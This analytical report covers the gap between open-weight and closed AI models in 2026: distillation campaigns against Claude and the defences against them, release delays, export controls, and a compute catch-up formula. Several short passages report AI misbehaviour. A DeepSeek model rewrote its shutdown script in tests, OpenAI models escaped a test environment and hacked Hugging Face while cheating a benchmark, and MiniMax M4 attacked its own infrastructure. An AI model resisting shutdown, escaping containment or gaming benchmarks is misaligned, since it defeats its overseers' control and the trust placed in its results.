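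Anthropic has tested how much difference hiding the reasoning makes. A student model trained on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8% (许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*). The 8.6-point difference is slightly larger than the 7-point gap between DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 when CAISI ran the same test. Measuring the full benefit of distillation would also require the score of a student trained without any of Claude's answers.

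Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also reports that a distilled student can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it trains on contain little about either. If so, distillation now transfers more than it did in 2023, probably because students copy the steps of an argument instead of only its conclusion.

None of this measures how distillation affects the gap between open-weight and closed models, and no published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to do so. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the American disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector either. A good test would be to train the same large model twice, with and without a closed model's outputs, and compare the results. The laboratories could run this test, but they have little reason to publish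 the results.

Experts disagree about how much distillation matters. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. According to Just Security, Brookings takes the more cautious view that large-scale distillation may partly explain how these laboratories get near the frontier with much less computing. Lambert doubts that distillation is a crucial factor and doesn't expect anyone to be able to measure its effect in months. But Lambert was responding to Anthropic's February report of 16 million exchanges, less than a tenth of the later total.

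The number of exchanges is a poor guide to the strength of a laboratory's models. Moonshot has the strongest open-weight model of the three, but MiniMax had almost four times as many exchanges in the February figures, and Alibaba had more than six times as many between May and July. This is only weak evidence against a large effect from distillation, since laboratories may have used other teacher models or escaped detection, but it suggests that a laboratory's own work matters a great deal.

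### The accusations

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation after R1 came out in January 2025, saying that DeepSeek had extracted the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek and others were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", according to Mahmood's testimony to the same committee. That month, Google reported an attack on its Gemini models involving 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

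Anthropic has published by far the most detail. Its February post covers the first three rows of this table, and its September report covers the rest. The daily averages are totals divided by the number of days.

| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | over 13 million | — |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February 2026 | over 3.4 million | — |
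| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | over 150,000 | — |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

Some exchanges did not produce training examples. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its training software. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, showed customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and saved at least some of those answers for training. If this is right, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service in that period may have partly tested Claude. Testers who run the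 downloaded weights avoid this problem.

The US government also made accusations of distillation in 2026. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, accused mostly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 22 July, six days after Moonshot presented Kimi K3, Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model (Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*).

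In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint warning that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government probably knew about their activities. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports the agencies' estimate that billions of tokens had been extracted since 2024. Anthropic's figures imply much more. Under Lambert's assumption about length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges alone would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, though many may have been short.

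### The replies

The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported on the February accusations, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer the Associated Press in September. DeepSeek's researchers did respond to the older accusation about R1 during peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. They told the reviewers that the model had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that their base model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text.

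The Chinese government has answered more forcefully. In July its commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that companies in both countries commonly distil (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). In September the ministry called the accusations groundless and distillation a neutral technique, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The charge of a double standard has some force, because many American developers train on the outputs of models they don't own, as Lambert's team did for Olmo 3. But it doesn't address the complaint about thousands of accounts with false identities.

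It is fairly well established that Chinese laboratories used Claude to make training data on a large scale. Anthropic traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies saw some of the same activity on their own services, and the US agencies reached a similar conclusion. However, Anthropic competes with the accused companies and supports export controls, and outsiders can't check its logs.

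The White House's claim about Kimi K3 is less certain. Claude Fable 5 came out in early June, about five weeks before K3, and Anthropic suspended it for part of that time. DeepSeek's much smaller V3 took about 57 days to train, so Moonshot had almost certainly finished most of K3's training before it could use Fable, but Fable's answers could have improved the final stages. Anthropic's September report mainly describes Moonshot using Claude Opus, an older line of models that would have been available for much longer.

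### Must a student stay behind its teacher?

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us". The argument needs three premises:

1. The student gets all its important abilities from the teacher's outputs.
2. A model that learns by imitation cannot become better than the model it imitates.
3. By the time the student is ready, the teacher's developer has something better.

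The second premise is true of pure imitation, because the classic distillation loss is lowest when the student copies the teacher's probabilities exactly, mistakes included. But laboratories can filter out the teacher's wrong answers before training the student. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem on 40% of its attempts, and the laboratory collects four attempts at each problem. If the attempts are independent, at least one is right for 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, of the problems. A student trained only on the correct answers can learn to succeed on its first attempt more often than the teacher does. As an example of a student overtaking its teacher, Lambert cites Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which was once ahead of the larger Opus, largely, he thinks, because Anthropic had distilled it well from unreleased versions of Opus.

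This premise is also weaker if a student can learn from several teachers. Suppose one teacher scores 80 in programming and 60 in science, and another scores the reverse. Both average 70, but a student that learned each subject from the better teacher could average 80. The US agencies say that Chinese companies targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, so the opportunity exists. But combining teachers is difficult. Interconnects notes that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse.

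The first premise does not hold for reinforcement learning, which rewards the student for success on its own attempts, whatever the teacher would have done. The teacher's ability therefore doesn't limit the student's. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Constantin reports that on Moonshot's own test of factual accuracy, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro.

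K3.1 Pro has probably also overtaken Claude Fable 5, the model K3 was allegedly distilled from. In Raschka's comparison, the first closed model to reach K3.1 Pro's score was the later Fable 5.1, so Fable 5 must have scored lower. Moonshot may also have used newer Claude answers, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the improvement. K3.1 Pro is still far behind current closed models on the longest of Amazon's test tasks.

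In reinforcement learning, the student model has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing, and a laboratory can't replace them with answers bought from another company. A laboratory that is short of processors can therefore use distillation to catch up with little computing, but it needs much more to go further.

The third premise is the strongest. Collecting answers can start almost immediately. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But the laboratory then has to filter the data and train, test and release its own model, while the closed developer keeps working. A laboratory that gets every new ability by copying will always be behind by at least the time this takes. Bessent's "never" is too strong, because a laboratory can copy what it lacks and then improve on it with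 its own training.

### What can closed developers do?

Checking accounts is the most obvious defence. Closed developers look for coordinated activity, ask suspicious customers to prove their identity and ban those who fail. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some less than two hours after they began. But bans alone have been a weak defence. When Anthropic shut down one group of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

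Hiding the teacher's reasoning makes each answer less useful for training. Anthropic shows customers a summary at most, and returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form so that Claude can continue a conversation. Distillers had also exposed the reasoning by changing earlier parts of a conversation, which Anthropic restricted in autumn 2026. The restriction applies to every API account using Claude Fable 5.2, but for several slightly older models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August (Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*). OpenAI combines similar protections with changes to how it trains its models (OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*).

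Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives a promising early estimate that the company's new methods have cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99%. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, and laboratories don't have to collect answers themselves. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route much harder to stop than direct attacks.

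Laboratories can also choose a model that is easier to distil. Z.ai tried to distil Fable's hacking skills, found that Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. Stronger safeguards at one company therefore only partly prevent distillation unless other companies match them.

Closed labs may be reluctant to block distillers, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and calls the lost revenue meaningful. But even at Fable's price of $50 per million tokens, a trillion tokens would bring in $50 million, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. Blocking also affects honest customers. Some developers have to rewrite their software, the filters block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, and Anthropic charges for certain blocked requests.

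Contract terms have had little visible effect. Closed developers have long forbidden customers to use a model's outputs to build a competitor, but Lambert knew of no action against smaller model builders who did so. A contract also doesn't bind someone who buys saved conversations from a third party. Copyright may not help much either, since it is unclear who owns what a model writes. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* calls questions about who owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

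New laws could allow penalties for distillation even without a contract. By July, members of Congress had proposed legislation against Chinese companies that distil American models without permission, according to Quartz (2026). The Trump administration has tried to treat distillation and openness as separate issues. It defends open-weight models while accusing Moonshot of theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Sanctions would matter most to a company like Moonshot, which wants licence fees from American cloud providers, and least to a laboratory that sells mainly in China. China might also retaliate, since its commerce ministry has promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington uses distillation as a reason to suppress Chinese companies.

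## Will developers keep releasing their best weights?

For an open-weight model to match a closed one, somebody has to build a model that good and then publish it. The lag on release day is the sum of two delays:

lag = time to build a matching model + time until its weights come out

For Kimi K3.1 Pro, measured against Claude Fable 5.1, the two delays were 52 and 12 days, or 64 days in total. American policy mostly affects the first. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended chip controls to processors that restricted companies rent in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes this rule and the measures against distillation as a sudden squeeze on Chinese developers.

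The second delay has no upper limit, because a developer can decide never to release a model's weights. A chip shortage may shorten this delay by making outside hosts more useful to the developer.

### What a growing laboratory gives up

Releasing its best weights costs a laboratory more as it gains customers. Suppose that doing so loses Z.ai a third of its sales (an invented figure), and that Z.ai keeps 24.6% of revenue after direct costs, as it does on API sales. The release would then cost it about $6 million a year at January's annualised revenue of $74 million. At August's $1.6 billion, it would cost about $130 million, or nearly $350 million if Z.ai had Anthropic's profit margin. The benefits probably grow more slowly, because a free model brings attention to an unknown company, and Z.ai was no longer unknown by August.

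On this reasoning, successful laboratories should be closing their best models. Recent releases show longer waits and stricter licences instead:

| Model | Launch as a service | Weights released | Delay | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 16 June | about a week | MIT |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days | Moonshot's own, revenue-gated |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 28 August | 14 days | Z.ai's own |
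| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October (preview) | 29 October | 23 days | Modified MIT |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4 or 5 November | 12 or 13 days | Moonshot's own, revenue-gated |

Developers are not generally moving towards closed weights yet. Z.ai published its flagship's weights even though its revenue had grown twentyfold in seven months. It replaced the MIT licence with its own terms, but kept MIT for the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash. Alibaba has long held back some of its larger models, but Meta returned to open weights in October and Amazon published its first large model in December.

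A two-week delay also helps the developer financially, because no other company can sell the model while interest in it is highest. At August's rate, Z.ai took in about $61 million every 14 days. Moonshot planned its delay from the start. Willison reported that on the day K3.1 Pro launched, the company promised to release the weights by 4 November. A laboratory that wanted to keep more of its sales could lengthen the delay by a few weeks with each model, without ever announcing a move to closed models. The lag between open-weight models and the frontier would grow by the same amount.

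### The GLM-5.3 delay

Z.ai gave a different reason for its wait. In a statement quoted by IT之家, it said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment because of the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities. Z.ai also wrote in the model card that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the later stages of training.

Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, Axios reports. The model also improved more than expected at exploiting them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2. On another test, it built working attacks for 105 of 869 tasks within two hours, up from 29. Closed models were still well ahead on both tests.

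*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. During the two weeks, Z.ai tested the model further and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It also added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring run on Z.ai's servers, so people who download the model get only the refusal training. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model.

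The delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights probably helped most by giving defenders time to find and repair flaws. It was a weak test of whether to publish at all, because Z.ai's launch post, quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, promised the weights "in two weeks" before the extra assessment had finished. Part of the wait may also have been normal, since The Context's *GLM-5.2 Ships Its Weights* (2026) mentions an announcement without weights the week before GLM-5.2's release.

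### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing

On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy under which safety concerns could stop a release. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model now needs one approval before DeepSeek offers it as a service and a separate one before DeepSeek releases its weights. DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

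| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | At least equal to that model, but below leading closed models | Risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without guardrails, committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the level of leading closed models | A documented safety margin below critical thresholds, and committee approval |

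Models can behave very differently when tested without their provider's filters. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% of tests with them.

GLM-5.3 shows how much a model's classification would depend on judgement. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored slightly above the leading closed models at finding flaws, which suggests L3, but far below them on ExploitBench, which suggests L2. DeepSeek relies on experts instead of fixed numbers, its own ethics committee gives the approval, and it doesn't promise to publish the full analysis for L3 models. So outsiders will find it hard to tell whether DeepSeek withheld a model for safety or for profit.

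The policy also ties DeepSeek's decisions to its competitors' releases. Each time Moonshot publishes a stronger model, the L1 limit rises and DeepSeek can release more under its standard procedure. The policy barely restricts a laboratory that is behind the open-weight frontier.

MiniMax withheld some capabilities from the public release of its new flagship, M4, instead of withholding the whole model. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, writes that the 2.7-trillion-parameter model broke published encryption schemes and attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure in testing. The company plans to offer the restricted capabilities only to a small number of approved research institutions in China.

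### Chinese policy

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, but it hasn't done so. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that it hasn't made a final decision. In a July speech, President Xi called for open source, but also for security and controllability. Open models put Chinese technology into products around the world and challenge American companies' high prices. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end open releases, because the authorities already control the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. A serious cyber threat to Chinese interests seems more likely to end them.

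Chinese officials have considered restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended talks on the subject in July, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October, two ministries published draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies, including large language models.

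The draft is milder than the talks suggested. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that open-source releases would get automatic licences, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them for use abroad. Overseas access through apps and APIs would need no licence. But officials would have a procedure for stopping a release, and a developer could avoid it by selling access to a closed service instead.

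### Washington's debate about a ban

American officials considered restricting Chinese models in 2025. The options included putting several laboratories on the Entity List (a trade blacklist) and making US companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who opposed regulation blocked all these options, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

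Kimi K3 revived the idea of a ban in July 2026. According to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the options now included sanctions and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After the technology industry protested, the administration backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. Mozilla also wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) confirms that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation.

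Congress was considering two narrower rules, but neither was law yet. One bill, H.R. 10670, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would apply to the Department of Defense and cover "derivative models", such as fine-tuned copies and models distilled from a Chinese one. Under these rules, an American company could still build a product on Kimi but couldn't sell it to the government. Some companies would then avoid Kimi altogether rather than maintain two versions.

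Even a full American ban wouldn't stop Moonshot from publishing its weights, and users in other countries could still download them. But a ban would cut the fees Moonshot can collect from American hosts, which might make a closed service more attractive to the company.

The White House's voluntary testing framework lets companies submit closed models for government review before release, but it doesn't cover open models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the unpublished framework states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, warned that this could help Chinese developers. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* instead proposes requiring every model, whatever its origin, to pass safety tests before it can be sold in the United States.

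### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

The protests included Nvidia's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), it began with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Mistral, and had 235 by early August. OpenAI and Google signed within days, but Anthropic did not.

The signatories say that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and protect customers from depending on one supplier. They accept that nobody can recall weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they don't think this justifies a ban. They argue that defenders need similar models if attackers use advanced AI, that outsiders can examine an open model for weaknesses, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

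Supporters of open weights gained a good example in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Closed models refused to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used an open model that it could run itself (Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026)). The incident shows that refusals can obstruct defenders, but not that everyone needs the weights, since closed developers could give verified security teams a version that refuses less.

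Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and pointed out that barring US businesses from using Chinese models would do little about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He asked for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

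The main disagreement is whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, and gives biology as the clearest case. A capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years. The letter's argument is much stronger for software, where the same model can find a flaw and help fix it, though hospitals and small companies often install fixes slowly. The same answer is unlikely to be right for both fields, which favours testing models by type of risk, as DeepSeek plans to do.

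Each side's position also suits its business. Nvidia sells more chips if more companies run models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. This doesn't contradict Amodei's denial, because a restriction can fall short of a ban. OpenAI's position is the least clear. It signed the letter, but three weeks later its president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open-weight models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

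### The European exemption

The European Union is the only one of these jurisdictions with a specific exemption for open models. Article 53 of its AI Act excuses their developers from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. To qualify, a model's licence must let anyone use, change and distribute it, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require a separate agreement from large commercial users. DeepSeek's MIT licence should qualify, but Moonshot's licence, whose terms depend on the user's revenue, probably doesn't.

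The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so a model reaches the threshold at:

tokens = 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × active parameters)

Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 104 billion active parameters, would reach the threshold at about 16 trillion training tokens. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling on 45 trillion, so Kimi is very likely over the threshold. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with at most 16 billion active parameters, would need more than 100 trillion tokens to reach it, so it is probably under, although the Commission can also designate smaller models.

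A developer above the threshold must test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act doesn't forbid publishing the weights, but reducing those risks is hard once anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards. The developers of the strongest models therefore have the most reason to keep their weights closed in Europe.

### If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing

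Few companies release the strongest open-weight models. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 tied for first among open-weight models in August with 60 points. Many more companies release large models that are a few months behind those two, including Amazon, Meta, Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab.

If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped releasing weights now, K3.1 Pro would remain available, but its lag behind closed models, 93 days on 3 December by Raschka's count, would keep growing until another developer released a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, which was 175 days behind on release, is a rough guide to how long that might take. Closed models first reached K3.1 Pro's score around 1 September, so a successor to Ergo with the same delay would match it in late February 2027, when the lag would have nearly doubled.

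Over a longer period, the average lag matters more than the lag at release, and it includes half the time between releases. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier when its weights came out. K3.1 Pro's weights came out 100 days later, when it was 64 days behind.

| Who leads the open-weight models | Lag on release day | Time between releases | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, as in late 2026 | 80 days | 100 days | 130 days (4 months) |
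| Others, releasing as often | 175 days | 100 days | 225 days (7 months) |
| Others, releasing half as often | 175 days | 200 days | 275 days (9 months) |

The lag would therefore grow by three to five months. The 175-day figure is based on a single model, but the Epoch Capabilities Index gives a similar result. On that index, Kimi K3 was six months behind on 1 September, and the best listed model from any developer other than Moonshot and Z.ai was 11 months behind.

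Ergo is American, so the estimate would be about the same if every Chinese laboratory stopped at once. That is more likely than it sounds, because the laboratories share a government. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek each had an independent 20% chance of stopping in a given year, the chance of all three stopping that year would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. If there were also a 10% chance that Beijing would order them all to stop, the total would rise to almost 11%. These numbers are invented, but a government order could matter far more than the companies' own decisions.

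The estimate may also be too low, because Amazon would have less reason to improve Ergo quickly. The strongest downloadable model would also improve more slowly without new releases from Moonshot or Z.ai, so DeepSeek's models would reach L2 sooner and need approval from the company's committee before anyone could download them.

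## Will the gap widen, hold or close?

As long as open-weight developers keep publishing their weights, the lag depends mostly on how fast they can match closed models. They are structurally behind if lasting causes, such as a shortage of processors, keep them behind release after release. If the lag came only from the timing of releases, it would sometimes fall to zero.

Chinese developers have never closed the gap. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Llama 3.1 405B, the open-weight model that matched the frontier for a while in the summer of 2024, came from Meta, which faced no export controls on its processors.

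### A simple catch-up model

A developer's effective computing power is the amount of hardware it uses, multiplied by how efficiently its methods turn computing into capability. Suppose a follower has a fraction f of the leader's effective power today, and its own power multiplies by r each year. After t years the follower has f × rᵗ. It reaches the leader's present level when this equals 1:

t = ln(1/f) ÷ ln(r)

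If a follower has a tenth of the leader's power and grows ninefold a year (r = 9), it needs ln(10) ÷ ln(9) = 1.05 years, or 12.6 months, to reach the leader's current level. If the leader's power also grows ninefold a year, f and the lag stay the same.

The formula also gives f for a known lag. With the same r, a lag of four months (a third of a year) gives f = 9^(−1/3) = 0.48, so the follower would need about half the leader's power.

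Most open-weight developers have far less than half the leaders' computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). So either r is higher than 9, or the followers get more out of their hardware than the leaders do, for example through distillation.

Current estimates suggest that r, the product of the growth rates for hardware and efficiency, is higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, while the world's total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The safety report cites efficiency growth of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*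 has a central estimate of sixfold, or ninefold if it counts only the models with the best methods. These efficiency estimates are very uncertain, and the sixfold one could be anywhere from 1 to 50.

The table combines them. It uses Epoch AI's average lags for early 2026, which are four months under its lenient definition of catching up and six months under its strict one.

| Yearly growth | r | Lag of a follower with a tenth of the leader's power | Power needed for a 4-month lag | Power needed for a 6-month lag |
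|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: hardware × 2.6, efficiency × 2 | 5.2 | 16.8 months | 58% | 44% |
| The example above | 9 | 12.6 months | 48% | 33% |
| Middle: hardware × 4, efficiency × 6 | 24 | 8.7 months | 35% | 20% |
| Fast: hardware × 5, efficiency × 9 | 45 | 7.3 months | 28% | 15% |

In the middle row, a six-month lag requires a fifth of the leader's computing power. A follower with a tenth of the leader's hardware would therefore have to use it about twice as efficiently. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold gap "several times", which would be more than enough.

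DeepSeek provides a rough check on the formula. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. DeepSeek's $2.8 billion a year is 7% of that. But Anthropic uses much of its computing to serve customers, which costs about $23 billion a year by Rhodium's estimates of its revenue and margin. That leaves roughly $17 billion for training and experiments. DeepSeek has few paying customers, so it can put most of its computing into research, which would give it about 15% as much research computing as Anthropic. With r at 24, the formula gives a lag of seven months, and CAISI measured about eight for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The close match is partly luck, since most of this spending came after V4-Pro's release in April and the cost of serving customers covers more than processors.

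The formula also assumes that everyone benefits equally from better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on this, attributing 88% of past efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to changes that save more computing power in larger training runs. A small laboratory gets less from these methods than a large one, so its share of effective computing power may be lower than its share of hardware.

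### Processors and export controls

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *Huawei Horinger* (2026) bases the estimate on satellite images of the site's cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips available to it. It puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, meaning that its chips can theoretically do as much arithmetic as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028, an increase of about three-quarters in 18 months. The world's capacity will quadruple in that time if it keeps growing at its recent rate.

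Huawei can't simply build more sites, because it can't make enough chips. In 2026 it will produce about 1.5 million AI chips and Nvidia about 5.9 million, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei will produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits next to an AI processor and feeds it data. Chinese factories make little of it, and Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory. The factories are expanding quickly, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in memory supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But by then Nvidia will get about nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte as Huawei, so Huawei's output from Chinese memory alone would still be around 1% of Nvidia's.

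These figures compare chip makers, but Chinese laboratories also use a great many Nvidia chips, few of which arrived legally. Although Washington had approved sales of H200 processors to China, a US official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Yet *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, about nine times the power of Horinger, have ended up in China.

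Part of their evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. The value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China, because many servers pass through other countries first. Some of these are ordinary servers that anyone may export, but those that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers.

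A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close these routes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American buyers are exempt.

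Suppliers reacted within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, that banks paused loans for related projects, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. One large loophole remained, because Chinese companies could still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

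The catch-up model gives a rough idea of how a chip shortage could widen the gap. Suppose efficiency improves sixfold a year for everyone, while hardware grows fourfold a year for the leader and 2.6-fold for the follower. The follower's computing power then shrinks relative to the leader's, and the lag grows by about two months every year. If the follower's hardware grows only 1.5-fold a year, the lag grows by more than five months a year.

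The leaders can also pay for their growth more easily. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. Anthropic's yearly spending on computing has risen from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $40 billion. Even if Chinese laboratories could fund such an expansion, they would still have to obtain the chips.

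### When closed models speed up research

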